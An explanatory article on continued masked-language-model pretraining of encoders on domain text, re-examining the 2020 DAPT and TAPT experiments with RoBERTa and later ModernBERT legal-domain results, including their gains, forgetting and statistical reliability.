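# Continued Masked-Language-Model Training on Domain Text and Its Effects on Pretrained Encoders

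## Masked language models and training them further on one kind of text

A masked language model is a neural network that learns by predicting hidden words in a text from the words on both sides. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known one, a Google model of the same name. After a model has learned from general text, researchers can resume its training on text from a single field, such as medical papers or court opinions. They do this, which they call continued pretraining, because it usually improves the model on tasks from that field, but it also changes the model in other ways, some of them unwelcome.

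### How the model learns from hidden words

BERT is an encoder, a network that turns text into vectors (lists of numbers). It processes the whole passage at once and generates no text, unlike GPT-style chat models, which work from left to right and generate the next word. People use BERT's vectors to sort documents, pick out names or match a search query to a page. The smaller version of BERT has 110 million weights in 12 layers, and its vectors are 768 numbers long.

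The model receives text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, so common words get one each and rare words are split into several. *BioBERT* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2019), a paper on a biomedical version of BERT, gives the example of "Immunoglobulin", which splits into seven tokens. This splitting lets the model represent any word, but much medical vocabulary reaches it in fragments.

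During training, a program picks 15% of the tokens at random. It replaces 80% of the picked tokens with a special mask symbol, replaces 10% with a random token and leaves the last 10% unchanged. In a passage of 200 tokens, it picks about 30, masks 24 of them, replaces three with random tokens and leaves three unchanged. The model has to predict the original token at all 30 positions. Devlin and colleagues left some of the picked tokens unmasked to reduce the mismatch between training and later use, when the mask symbol never appears.

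The 15% masking rate is a convention, and probably not the best choice. Wettig, Gao and colleagues (2022) found in *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* that masking 40% worked better for models the size of the larger BERT on two standard English benchmarks. Even with 80% masking, models kept 95% of their performance, measured after further training on labelled tasks. Masking more leaves less context, which makes each prediction harder, but it gives the model more predictions to learn from in each passage.

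At each hidden position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The masked loss is the average of minus the log of the probability that it assigned to the right one:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M}\log P_\theta(t_i \mid T_M)$$

Here $M$ is the set of hidden positions, $|M|$ is their number, $t_i$ is the original token at position $i$, $T_M$ is the text with those positions hidden, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. Some papers, including *Entropy-aware Masking for Masked Language Modeling* (2026), use the sum without dividing by $|M|$. The average makes it easier to compare texts of different lengths. A lower loss is better, and a model that gave every original token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

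Take the sentence "This is a great ___." It comes from Hugging Face's *Fine-tuning a masked language model*, a tutorial by a company that hosts public models. The tutorial uses DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. Before any domain training, the model's top five words for the gap are "deal", "success", "adventure", "idea" and "feat". After training on film reviews they are "movie", "film", "story", "movies" and "character". The tutorial gives the rankings without probabilities, so the following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose the hidden word is "movie", and training raises its probability from 0.02 to 0.30:

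- Before: $-\ln 0.02 = 3.91$
- After: $-\ln 0.30 = 1.20$

Now suppose the hidden word was "deal", and its probability dropped from 0.10 to 0.01. The loss on that sentence rises from 2.30 to 4.61. Probabilities over the vocabulary add up to one, so raising the probabilities of "movie" and "film" in this sentence lowers the total probability of the other words.

The tutorial reports that perplexity, the exponential of the loss, fell from 21.75 to 11.32 on reviews kept out of training. The loss therefore fell from 3.08 to 2.43, and the geometric mean of the probability assigned to the correct token rose from about 4.6% to 8.8%. The training used only 10,000 chunks of text, each 128 tokens long.

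### Three stages, and too many names for the second

Continued pretraining comes between two other kinds of training. The first, general pretraining, uses a large, mixed body of text. For BERT, this was 3.3 billion words from English Wikipedia and a collection of books. BERT also learned to tell whether one sentence followed another in the original document, a task that many later encoders were not trained on.

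In the second stage, training resumes from a checkpoint (a saved state of the weights), with the same masking and loss but new text. This is appealing mainly because the new text needs no labels. A hospital, for example, may have millions of notes but only a few hundred that a doctor has annotated. The general text is the source domain and the new text is the target domain. In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) describe a domain as a distribution over language that characterises a topic or genre, and they acknowledge that the boundaries are fuzzy. In their samples, Amazon reviews and news articles shared 40% of their most frequent words. They named the method domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) when it uses a large body of text from the field, and task-adaptive pretraining (TAPT) when it uses only the unlabelled text of one task's dataset.

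Supervised fine-tuning comes last and, unlike the earlier stages, needs labels. A small classification layer replaces the layer that predicted words. BERT puts a special marker at the start of every input, and the final vector at that marker, $c$, serves as a summary of the whole text. The new layer multiplies $c$ by a matrix $W$ with one row per class and turns the results into probabilities, $\text{softmax}(Wc)$. The loss is minus the log probability of the correct label. Training adjusts both the newly initialized $W$ and all of the encoder's existing weights. For tasks that label individual words, the layer uses each token's vector instead.

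The second stage usually takes far more computing time than the third. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Contextualized Embeddings for Sequence Labeling*, Han and Eisenstein (2019) needed 12 hours on one graphics card for the domain text and another 30 minutes for the labelled task. Lee and colleagues trained one version of BioBERT for about 23 days on eight cards. So a group often does the second stage once and publishes the checkpoint for others to fine-tune.

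The names for these stages are inconsistent. Han and Eisenstein call the second stage "domain tuning" and the third "task tuning". Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *BERT Post-Training for Review Reading Comprehension and Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis*, call the second stage "post-training". Hugging Face calls it "fine-tuning" in the title of its tutorial, and other authors call it "MLM fine-tuning". *A Novel Two-Step Fine-Tuning Pipeline for Cold-Start Active Learning in Text Classification* (2024) treats masked training on unlabelled text as the first step of fine-tuning and training on labels as the second. A reader of "we fine-tuned BERT on clinical notes" therefore can't tell whether labels were involved. The convention of using "fine-tuning" only for the supervised stage and "continued pretraining" for the one before it avoids this ambiguity.

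### Why the second stage has side effects

Continued pretraining keeps the objective and swaps the text. Each training step nudges the weights in whatever direction lowers the masked loss on the target domain:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}(\theta)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The source domain appears nowhere in this formula. It matters only through the starting point, the weights that general pretraining left behind. If a step happens to make the model worse at encyclopedia articles, the loss doesn't register it.

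The second stage of training can change every weight, and the same weights process different kinds of text. The ones that process "discharge" in a hospital note also process it in an article about rivers. The second stage adds no new layer that could absorb some of the change, as the classification layer can during fine-tuning, so all the change must happen in the existing weights.

Damage is not inevitable, because a large network may have room for both uses of a word and can often tell them apart by context. "This is a great ___" is hard because it offers so little context. Researchers therefore need to measure how much the model loses on its old domain, which they call forgetting.

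It helps to separate two kinds of change. An intended effect is one that the training was meant to produce, such as better results on target-domain tasks. A collateral effect is any other change, whether harmful, harmless or useful. Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues (2019), in *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings*, report an example of each from the same model. They continued BERT's training on about two million notes from an American hospital's intensive care unit. On MedNLI, a test of whether one clinical statement follows from another, accuracy rose from 77.6% to 80.8%. That was the point of the exercise. But on a 2006 dataset for de-identification, where the model must find names and other identifying details in patient records, the score fell from 93.9 to 91.5. (The score is F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100.)

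De-identification is a clinical task too, so the loss is surprising at first. Alsentzer and colleagues attribute it to a difference in the text. The hospital notes had placeholder symbols in place of names, whereas the test records had realistic invented names. Training on millions of sentences with placeholders had therefore fitted the model to text unlike the test records.

The explanation is plausible, but their own results complicate it. When they started from BioBERT instead of BERT and trained on the same notes, the score only fell from 94.8 to 94.7. Both runs used the same placeholders, so if the placeholders did the harm, something about the biomedical starting point protected against it. The paper has no experiment that would show what. They suggested a test, putting invented names into the training notes, but left it for later work.

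Whether a change is an unwanted side effect also depends on what the model is for. In BioBERT, the nearest neighbours of "discharge" were "admission", "wave" and "sight". After the model was trained further on hospital notes, they all related to running a hospital. A hospital would consider this an improvement, but someone searching a general archive might not.

### From ULMFiT to BioBERT and its successors

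The three-stage method is older than BERT. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, trained a language model on 103 million words of Wikipedia, continued on the text of the target task, and then trained a classifier. Their method, ULMFiT, used an older kind of network (an LSTM) that predicted the next word rather than a masked one. It cut errors by 18 to 24% on most of the datasets they tried. They argued that however varied the general text is, the target text will likely follow a different distribution. They also tried to limit forgetting, partly by giving lower layers smaller training steps. BERT appeared in October 2018, and within months Lee and colleagues had continued training it on up to 18 billion words of biomedical abstracts and articles. They kept BERT's vocabulary of words and word fragments so that the two models would stay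 interchangeable. Several more papers appeared in April 2019, including one by Xu and colleagues on customer reviews, one by Alsentzer and colleagues on a clinical model, and *ClinicalBERT* (2019), whose separate clinical model predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

Han and Eisenstein published in the same month and tested on the original domain as well as the new one. Their task was to label parts of speech in English from the 15th to 17th centuries, using labelled examples only from modern text. Plain BERT had trouble with this; one tagger mislabelled 216 of 272 occurrences of "thee". Masked training on the historical text raised accuracy from 85.3% to 89.8%, and nearly all of the gain came from words absent from the modern labelled data. Accuracy on modern English stayed at 98.2%.

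That last number is encouraging, but it slightly overstates how well the method works. Han and Eisenstein mixed an equal amount of modern text into the masked training, a precaution now known as replay, and then did the supervised training on modern text. The result therefore applies to the whole procedure and doesn't show that training on historical text alone would have been harmless. In 2020, Gururangan and colleagues ran the comparison across four domains and eight tasks and found that the second stage of masked training usually helped.

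### Why people still build encoders

Encoders remain useful alongside large generative models because they take little compute to run, which matters to anyone with millions of documents to index or classify. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024) noted in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* that more than half of the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face were encoders for retrieval. Many of these now find the passages that a large generative model needs to answer a question. A lot of such systems still ran on the original BERT, which accepts at most 512 tokens at a time.

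Their replacement, ModernBERT, comes in two sizes, with 149 million and 395 million weights. It accepts up to 8,192 tokens and was trained on 2 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific writing, with 30% of tokens hidden instead of 15%. To support later adaptation, Warner and colleagues held the learning rate constant for most of the run, which makes it easier to resume training from a saved checkpoint, and released the intermediate checkpoints.

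In *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models*, Stammbach (2026) found that further training on 8.3 million US court opinions improved ModernBERT on tasks built from such opinions, even though its original training data was already roughly 500 times the size of BERT's. Stammbach guesses that the original data contained little case law, which is hard to check because ModernBERT's developers did not publish the details of their corpus. Stammbach also argues that a small model is useful because an encoder can run in-house, whereas a public defender who sends client documents to a commercial service may lose the legal privilege that protects them.

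*Clinical ModernBERT* (2025) applied the ModernBERT architecture to medical text. *PVminer* (2026) continued training the 2018 BERT checkpoints on messages between patients and their care providers, which took three days for the smaller model and seven for the larger. *HUKUKBERT* (2026) presents an encoder for Turkish law that correctly filled 84.4% of the blanks in a test on court decisions, compared with 63.7% for a standard Turkish BERT. The gap can't be attributed to the legal text alone, because the new model also has a custom tokenizer. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (Touchent and de la Clergerie, May 2026) aimed to improve on continued masked training, but still described it as the standard way to adapt an encoder.

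## The 2020 experiments on domain text and task text

By early 2020, several groups had improved BERT's performance on one field's tasks by continuing its training on that field's text, a method called domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT). It was still unclear whether a better model would need this extra training. BERT was trained on Wikipedia and books, so hospital notes and customer reviews differed somewhat from its training data. RoBERTa, a 2019 model with the same architecture, was trained on more than 160 gigabytes of text, including news, stories and web pages linked from Reddit. If that mixture already covered most written English, DAPT would add little.

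At the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2020, Gururangan and colleagues presented experiments in which they continued training RoBERTa-base, the smaller version of the model, on text from four domains. They tested the results on eight classification tasks, two from each domain. Earlier studies had each covered a single domain, so they couldn't show whether the benefit depended on how much the domain differed from the model's original training text or on how much labeled data the task had.

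### How far a domain lies from the original text

The four domains were biomedical papers (7.55 billion tokens), computer science papers (8.10 billion), news articles (6.66 billion) and Amazon reviews (2.11 billion). Before training anything, Gururangan and colleagues estimated how different each one was from the text RoBERTa had already seen. They sampled 50,000 documents per domain, or 150,000 for reviews, which are short. They dropped very common words such as "the" and kept the 10,000 most frequent of the rest. Writing $V_A$ and $V_B$ for two such word lists, the overlap between two domains is the percentage of words on both:

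$$\text{overlap}(A,B) = 100 \times \frac{|V_A \cap V_B|}{10{,}000}$$

The 40% overlap between reviews and news therefore means about 4,000 shared words.

RoBERTa's developers had not released their training text, so Gururangan and colleagues built a stand-in from similar sources. News and reviews overlapped strongly with it, while biomedical and computer science papers overlapped much less, so the team predicted that DAPT would help most in those two scientific fields.

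The measure is crude because it registers whether a word is common in a domain but not what the word means there, so "cell" counts as shared between a biology paper and a phone review. The stand-in also included articles from RealNews, the collection that supplied the news domain, which must have raised the overlap with news. Including them is defensible because RoBERTa had trained on news, but it makes the comparison less independent. Gururangan and colleagues cite one contrary result, a 2019 finding by Matthew Peters and colleagues that a related measure, based on word frequencies, did not predict BERT's performance across the genres of one inference dataset.

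### Two ways to continue the training

For DAPT, Gururangan and colleagues adapted a separate model to each of four domains, training each for 12,500 steps with 2,048 passages per step. That comes to 25.6 million passages per model, or about one pass through the domain's text.

A single task's dataset holds far less text, so task-adaptive pretraining (TAPT) made 100 passes over it, hiding a different random 15% of the tokens each time. For the smaller datasets, each step used 256 passages, so a task with 1,688 examples took only about 660 steps, each an eighth the size of a DAPT step.

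They also tried training on domain text first and then on task text. They suspected the reverse order would make the model forget the task text, but they didn't test it.

They then fine-tuned every version in the same supervised way, using five seeds. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights of the new classification layer and the order of the examples. Each domain had only one adapted model, so the five DAPT scores for a task share the same 12,500 steps of masked training. The spread between them therefore reflects random variation in fine-tuning but not in the domain training.

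### Eight tasks and their scores

In the biomedical tasks, the model identifies how a chemical and a protein are related (ChemProt) and what role each sentence plays in a clinical trial abstract (RCT). In the computer science tasks, it identifies why one paper cites another (ACL-ARC) and how two scientific terms are related (SciERC). The news tasks are to judge whether an article is extremely partisan (Hyperpartisan) and to identify an article's topic (AGNews). The review tasks are to judge whether an Amazon review is helpful (Helpfulness) and whether a film review is positive (IMDB).

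The number of labelled examples ranges from 515 for Hyperpartisan to about 180,000 for RCT. (One table in the paper lists 18,040 for RCT, apparently missing a digit.) ChemProt, ACL-ARC, SciERC and Hyperpartisan all have fewer than 5,000, which Gururangan and colleagues treat as low-resource.

These are the mean F1 scores on the test sets, with the standard deviation across seeds after each:

| Task | Test items | RoBERTa | DAPT | TAPT | DAPT+TAPT |
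|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemProt | 3,469 | 81.9 ± 1.0 | 84.2 ± 0.2 | 82.6 ± 0.4 | 84.4 ± 0.4 |
| RCT | 30,135 | 87.2 ± 0.1 | 87.6 ± 0.1 | 87.7 ± 0.1 | 87.8 ± 0.1 |
| ACL-ARC | 139 | 63.0 ± 5.8 | 75.4 ± 2.5 | 67.4 ± 1.8 | 75.6 ± 3.8 |
| SciERC | 974 | 77.3 ± 1.9 | 80.8 ± 1.5 | 79.3 ± 1.5 | 81.3 ± 1.8 |
| Hyperpartisan | 65 | 86.6 ± 0.9 | 88.2 ± 5.9 | 90.4 ± 5.2 | 90.0 ± 6.6 |
| AGNews | 7,600 | 93.9 ± 0.2 | 93.9 ± 0.2 | 94.5 ± 0.1 | 94.6 ± 0.1 |
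| Helpfulness | 25,000 | 65.1 ± 3.4 | 66.5 ± 1.4 | 68.5 ± 1.9 | 68.7 ± 1.8 |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 95.0 ± 0.2 | 95.4 ± 0.1 | 95.5 ± 0.1 | 95.6 ± 0.1 |

DAPT beat plain RoBERTa on seven tasks and tied on AGNews. TAPT beat RoBERTa on all eight and beat DAPT on five, even though it uses very little text. DAPT beat TAPT on the other three, by a clear margin on ACL-ARC and smaller margins on ChemProt and SciERC.

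The scores fit the prediction from vocabulary, but the number of labels explains them about as well. DAPT added 12.4 and 3.5 points on the computer science tasks, which both have few labels, and only 1.6 and 0.0 on the news tasks. On the four tasks with plenty of labels, it never added more than 1.4 points. One of those four, RCT, comes from a distant domain, yet it gained only 0.4 points, the same as IMDB.

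In another experiment, Gururangan and colleagues separated the effects of label scarcity and domain distance by cutting RCT to 500 labelled examples and keeping the rest of the task the same. DAPT's gain rose from 0.4 points with the full training set to 3.2 points with the smaller one (from 79.3 to 82.5). So DAPT helps more when labels are scarce. It may also help more in distant domains, but eight tasks are too few to show that when the two factors vary together so closely.

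With the combined method, RoBERTa beat the previous best score on only one of the seven tasks that had an earlier published score, ACL-ARC, where the previous best was 71.0. On RCT, it reached 87.8, compared with a best published score of 92.9.

### How much of the gain holds up

Each task also has a development set, a separate group of labelled examples for tuning. Gururangan and colleagues published those scores in an appendix, which allows a check that the main tables don't offer. A real improvement should appear on both sets. The differences from plain RoBERTa, in points of F1, are:

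| Task | DAPT, test | DAPT, dev. | TAPT, test | TAPT, dev. | Both, test | Both, dev. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemProt | +2.3 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.2 | +2.5 | +0.9 |
| RCT | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| ACL-ARC | +12.4 | +1.9 | +4.4 | +1.9 | +12.6 | +7.3 |
| SciERC | +3.5 | +4.6 | +2.0 | +2.1 | +4.0 | +4.2 |
| Hyperpartisan | +1.6 | −4.9 | +3.8 | −1.3 | +3.4 | −3.2 |
| AGNews | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
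| Helpfulness | +1.4 | +1.0 | +3.4 | +3.7 | +3.6 | +3.9 |
| IMDB | +0.4 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.9 |

The two sets of scores presumably come from the same five fine-tuned models, so agreement between them helps rule out a lucky choice of test items but not lucky training runs.

The paper's largest gain is on ACL-ARC, and it is also the one that most needs checking. DAPT added 12.4 points on the 139 test items but only 1.9 on the 114 development items. Most of the difference comes from the baseline, plain RoBERTa, which scored 71.3 on the development set and 63.0 on the test set. The DAPT model scored 73.2 and 75.4.

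Differences between seeds can't easily account for the test result. With five runs on each side, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{5.8^2}{5} + \frac{2.5^2}{5}} \approx 2.8$$

and 12.4 is more than four times that. The weak point is the small number of test items, together with the way the score works. For all tasks except ChemProt and RCT, Gururangan and colleagues used macro-F1, which computes F1 separately for each class and then averages the classes with equal weight. ACL-ARC has six classes. Suppose that one of them had only five test items and that a model found two of them, with no false alarms. Its F1 for that class would be 57. If it found two more, the class score would rise to 89 and the overall score would rise by more than five points, all because of two citations.

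*Should We Be Pre-training?* (Dery, Michel and colleagues, 2021) later reported 68.6 for DAPT on ACL-ARC rather than 75.4, though with a smaller computer science corpus and possibly other differences in the recipe. DAPT probably helps on this task, but a 12-point gain is not a reliable expectation. The evidence for the combined method is stronger, since it gained 7.3 points even on the development set.

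The Hyperpartisan results are even less reliable, and they offer no usable evidence that any of the three methods helped. The development and test sets have 65 articles each, so one article is worth about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy, and DAPT's 1.6-point gain on the test set is roughly one article. On the development set, DAPT lost 4.9 points, and plain RoBERTa scored higher than all three adapted versions. Gururangan and colleagues also report discarding "degenerate" seeds on this task and drawing new ones. Runs on very small datasets do sometimes collapse, and including the collapsed runs would have obscured any other differences. But they don't define "degenerate" or say how many runs they replaced for each method, so the averages would hide it if one method collapsed more often than another.

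"Don't Stop Pretraining" reports that domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) followed by task-adaptive pretraining (TAPT) was best on every task, with a footnote that on Hyperpartisan it only matched TAPT to within a standard deviation. By average score, the combination was best on seven of the eight tasks, leading the better single method by 0.1 to 0.5 points. On the development set, it didn't lead on SciERC. The combination is still attractive in practice because it avoids having to guess which single method will suit a new task. TAPT did better than DAPT on Helpfulness, for example, but worse on ChemProt.

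The gains that hold up are mostly modest. DAPT improves SciERC by about four points on both the test and development sets, which is around three times the standard error on the test set and five times on the development set. Its gain on ChemProt is probably real but could be anywhere from one to two points. The small gains on RCT and IMDB are credible because those tasks have tens of thousands of test items and their scores barely vary between seeds. On IMDB, the combined method's 0.6-point gain means roughly 150 fewer mistakes in 25,000 reviews.

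TAPT's gains on AGNews, IMDB and SciERC are also larger than chance would likely produce, but its gain on ChemProt is not. The results on the Helpfulness dataset are less clear. Plain RoBERTa's scores varied so much there (a standard deviation of 3.4) that DAPT's gain of 1.4 points could easily be due to chance, while TAPT's gain of about 3.5 points is roughly twice its standard error.

### Adapting to the wrong domain

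DAPT trains a model on relevant text, but it also adds 12,500 training steps, which alone might have helped. To check this, Gururangan and colleagues paired each task with a model adapted to a different domain, using the vocabulary measure to guide the pairings. The news tasks got the computer science model, the review tasks the biomedical model, the computer science tasks the news model, and the biomedical tasks the reviews model.

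Models adapted to the right domain scored higher than models adapted to the wrong one on all eight tasks. The wrong-domain models scored below RoBERTa without adaptation on five tasks and tied with it on Helpfulness. The largest drop was on Hyperpartisan, from 86.6 to 76.4. Scores also fell from 81.9 to 79.4 on ChemProt, from 95.0 to 94.1 on IMDB and from 93.9 to 93.5 on AGNews, with a smaller drop on RCT.

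These losses seem more reliable than many of the gains because all five also appear on the development set. Even Hyperpartisan, whose results are erratic elsewhere, fell by 12.4 points on that set, from 84.0 to 71.6. The warning about discarded seeds still applies, but a few odd articles would not easily explain a drop of more than ten points on both sets.

The AGNews models were fine-tuned on 115,000 labelled news articles after masked training on computer science papers, yet they still scored slightly below a model that had never seen those papers. Supervised training with plenty of labels evidently doesn't undo all the effects of training on the wrong text. The paper's separate table of masked losses also shows models getting worse at text outside their new domain.

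Training on news text probably had almost no effect on the computer science tasks, and the small test sets made it look helpful. On those test sets, the news model scored 66.4 on ACL-ARC, against 63.0 for plain RoBERTa, and 79.2 on SciERC, against 77.3. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that any additional text may be useful in some cases, but the development-set results in their appendix make this doubtful. There, the news model scored 3.2 points lower than plain RoBERTa on ACL-ARC and only 0.1 points higher on SciERC.

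The harm also seems to depend on which wrong domain the model was trained on. When Gururangan and colleagues used the news model instead of the biomedical one for the review tasks, IMDB stayed at 95.0 and Helpfulness scored 65.5, slightly above plain RoBERTa. Reviews and news share much of their subject matter, and a lot of text labeled "news" could pass for another domain. For example, the researchers found an IMDB review of the 1940 film *The Shop Around the Corner* and a news article recommending the same film for Christmas, as well as a phone review that closely resembled a technology column.

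### When training on one task hurts another

TAPT can go wrong even inside a single domain. Gururangan and colleagues ran masked training on one task's text and then fine-tuned the model on the labels of the other task from the same domain. For the biomedical and computer science pairs, the test scores were:

| Task | RoBERTa | TAPT on its own text | TAPT on the other task's text |
|---|---|---|---|
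| ChemProt | 81.9 | 82.6 | 80.4 |
| RCT | 87.2 | 87.7 | 87.1 |
| ACL-ARC | 63.0 | 67.4 | 64.1 |
| SciERC | 77.3 | 79.3 | 79.1 |

"Don't Stop Pretraining" describes the transfer as harmful, since each score in the last column is lower than the one beside it. This was an early measurement of a collateral effect. But the scores might be lower either because another task's text damages the model or because it doesn't give the benefit that the task's own text gives. Comparison with plain RoBERTa is a better test for damage, and there only ChemProt scores clearly lower, by 1.5 points on the test set and 2.1 on the development set. RCT barely changes, and the two computer science tasks still score higher than with plain RoBERTa.

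The one clear case of damage is surprising because the two datasets involved, ChemProt and RCT, both consist of abstracts of medical or biological papers, which most people would group together. But RCT's abstracts describe clinical trials, including their patients, doses and follow-up periods, while ChemProt's describe how molecules interact.

The length of training may also have mattered. RCT has so many examples that 100 passes through it take about 8,800 steps, compared with 12,500 for a full DAPT run. In the computer science pair, training on the borrowed text took roughly 700 to 1,300 steps, each with far fewer examples. The one clearly damaged model had therefore also trained on borrowed text for far longer than the others. Gururangan and colleagues didn't vary the length separately, and they attribute the effect to differences between the texts of tasks within a domain. They add that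 these differences could explain why TAPT still helps after DAPT.

### Finding more text like the task's own

TAPT is cheap, but a small dataset gives it very little to work with. DAPT has plenty of text, most of it only loosely related to any one task. Gururangan and colleagues tried a compromise, which was to search the domain's text for sentences resembling those of the task and to add them to the TAPT text. The procedure went as follows:

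1. They took a million sentences from the domain and removed duplicates.
2. They trained a small language model called VAMPIRE on them. It treats a sentence as an unordered bag of words, which makes it fast enough to process millions of sentences.
3. They used VAMPIRE to turn every task sentence and every domain sentence into a vector.
4. For each task sentence, they found the $k$ domain sentences with the closest vectors, measuring closeness by the cosine of the angle between two vectors.
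5. They pooled these neighbours with the task's text and continued RoBERTa's masked training on the result.

They tried $k$ = 50, 150 and 500. For comparison, they also added 50 randomly chosen domain sentences per task sentence.

With 500 neighbours, the ACL-ARC score rose to 75.5, level with DAPT and up from 67.4 with ordinary TAPT. The ChemProt score reached 83.3, between the 82.6 of TAPT and the 84.2 of DAPT. On the version of RCT with 500 labels, the score rose steadily with the number of neighbours, from 79.8 with none to 81.7 with 500.

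It's less clear that the search for neighbours caused the improvement. At 50 sentences each, neighbours scored higher than random sentences by 1.4 points on ChemProt, 1.0 on ACL-ARC and 0.2 on RCT. On the development sets, the advantage was zero on ChemProt and 0.1 on RCT, and on ACL-ARC random sentences scored 8.6 points higher (78.7 to 70.1). There was no random comparison at 150 or 500 sentences. The experiments therefore give decent evidence that adding domain text to TAPT helps, but very little evidence that the added text has to resemble the task.

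Some of the neighbours listed in the appendix suggest why. One RCT sentence describes treatment of the molars of 40 children aged five to nine. Its closest matches include a relevant sentence on lasers for tooth decay, but also one about how much television boys and girls watch at primary school and one about resuscitating young children. A model that ignores word order can match sentences on words like "children", "aged" and "primary" even when they have nothing to do with teeth.

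### Curated text and what each method costs

Text from the task's own source did better. People who build a labelled dataset often collect far more text than they can afford to label, and the remainder comes from the same place as the labelled part. Gururangan and colleagues used such leftovers for three tasks and called the method Curated-TAPT. For RCT they created the leftovers artificially, by keeping the labels of 500 examples and treating the rest of the training set as unlabelled. They also recorded what each method costs on this version of the task:

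| Masked training | Steps | Documents | Storage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain RoBERTa) | – | – | – | 79.3 |
| TAPT | 200 | 500 | 80 KB | 79.8 |
| TAPT + 50 neighbours | 1,100 | 24,000 | 3 MB | 80.8 |
| TAPT + 150 neighbours | 3,200 | 66,000 | 8 MB | 81.2 |
| TAPT + 500 neighbours | 9,000 | 185,000 | 24 MB | 81.7 |
| Curated-TAPT | 8,800 | 180,000 | 27 MB | 83.4 |
| DAPT | 12,500 | 25 million | 47 GB | 82.5 |
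| DAPT+TAPT | 12,600 | 25 million | 47 GB | 83.0 |

The runs with 500 neighbours and with curated text are easy to compare because they used almost the same amount of text and number of steps. The curated text scored 1.7 points higher, and 1.8 higher on the development set. It also beat DAPT by 0.9 points on both sets, with less than a thousandth of the storage. The spread between seeds was less than a point and each set had about 30,000 items, so this is some of the best evidence in the paper that the right text can beat a much larger amount of roughly suitable text. Running DAPT before Curated-TAPT raised the score a little further, to 83.8.

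Gururangan and colleagues point out that Curated-TAPT reached 95% of the best score with full labels (83.4 against 87.8) while using 0.3% of the labels. But plain RoBERTa with the same 500 labels already reached 90% of that best score. The curated text closed about half of the remaining gap, which is still a large gain from text that nobody had to label.

Curated text helped less on the other two tasks. On IMDB, which comes with 50,000 extra unlabelled reviews, it raised the development score from 95.4 to 95.8. On Hyperpartisan, the score with curated text was 89.9 (standard deviation 9.5), slightly below ordinary TAPT's 90.4, despite the paper's claim that curated text improved on earlier results for all three datasets.

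Gururangan and colleagues report that TAPT trained nearly 60 times faster than DAPT, which matches the ratio of training steps. (They also report that DAPT needed 5.8 million times as much storage as TAPT, but 47 GB divided by 80 KB is about 590,000.) On this task, however, TAPT on 500 examples raised the score by only half a point, well within the spread between seeds. The neighbour method saves a great deal of storage but less computing time than one might expect. With 500 neighbours it took 9,000 steps, 72% of a DAPT run, and still scored lower than DAPT.

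The table also leaves out the work of collecting curated text, which may not exist for a given task. It overstates DAPT's requirements for anyone with several tasks in one field, because they can train the domain model once and reuse it, adding a short TAPT run for each task. The ChemProt result is a reason not to reuse the TAPT runs in the same way.

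## Repeats with other encoders and later challenges

Gururangan and colleagues showed that RoBERTa still improved with further training on domain text. ModernBERT is a harder test because its 2 trillion tokens of training text might already include enough medical and legal text to make a second stage pointless. Several groups have tested this, and others have asked whether it makes sense to start from a general model.

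### ModernBERT and American court opinions

Stammbach continued the masked training of both sizes of ModernBERT on US court opinions, about 13 billion words in all, hiding 30% of the tokens in passages of up to 8,192 tokens. Each run took 60 to 72 hours on one graphics card. Stammbach also trained a second pair of models on the same opinions from random weights, using a legal vocabulary borrowed from an earlier project. The tests, each with five seeds, covered four tasks:

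- SCOTUS: sort Supreme Court opinions into 14 issue areas.
- CaseHOLD: pick the correct holding (what a court decided on a point of law) from several options.
- LePaRD: given the text leading up to a citation, find the passage that the judge cited.
- BarExam QA: given a made-up case from a bar exam, find the legal paragraph that bears on it.

The scores for SCOTUS and CaseHOLD are F1. The scores for LePaRD and BarExam QA are the percentage of queries for which the right passage is in the top ten results.

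| Task | Size | ModernBERT | Continued on opinions | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOTUS | base | 65.3 ± 0.8 | 67.5 ± 0.9 | 63.4 ± 0.9 |
| SCOTUS | large | 68.6 ± 1.2 | 69.3 ± 1.1 | – |
| CaseHOLD | base | 74.8 ± 0.3 | 76.1 ± 0.2 | 74.9 ± 0.4 |
| CaseHOLD | large | 76.9 ± 0.7 | 78.6 ± 0.1 | 75.0 ± 0.7 |
| LePaRD | base | 70.6 ± 0.1 | 71.5 ± 0.0 | 72.2 ± 0.0 |
| LePaRD | large | 73.9 ± 0.1 | 74.8 ± 0.1 | 73.4 ± 0.0 |
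| BarExam QA | base | 2.6 ± 0.3 | 5.3 ± 0.6 | 6.5 ± 0.4 |
| BarExam QA | large | 5.7 ± 0.4 | 11.8 ± 0.8 | 10.5 ± 0.0 |

(One cell is empty because the paper repeats the base model's numbers there, apparently by mistake. Its headings for the two kinds of F1 on SCOTUS also look swapped, so the scores above are probably macro-F1.)

Continued training raised all eight scores. The 95% confidence intervals suggest that only the large model's 0.7-point gain on SCOTUS could easily be due to chance. However, as in the 2020 experiments, the seeds varied only the fine-tuning. The gains on BarExam QA look large, but the starting scores were close to zero, and even the best model missed the right paragraph 88% of the time.

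Before adaptation, the base model scored slightly below the best earlier results from BERT-era models, 65.9 on SCOTUS and 75.4 on CaseHOLD. After adaptation, it exceeded both. Stammbach expects no such benefit on legal tasks very different from US court opinions, and the adapted models' fill-in-the-blank scores on European human rights terms fell.

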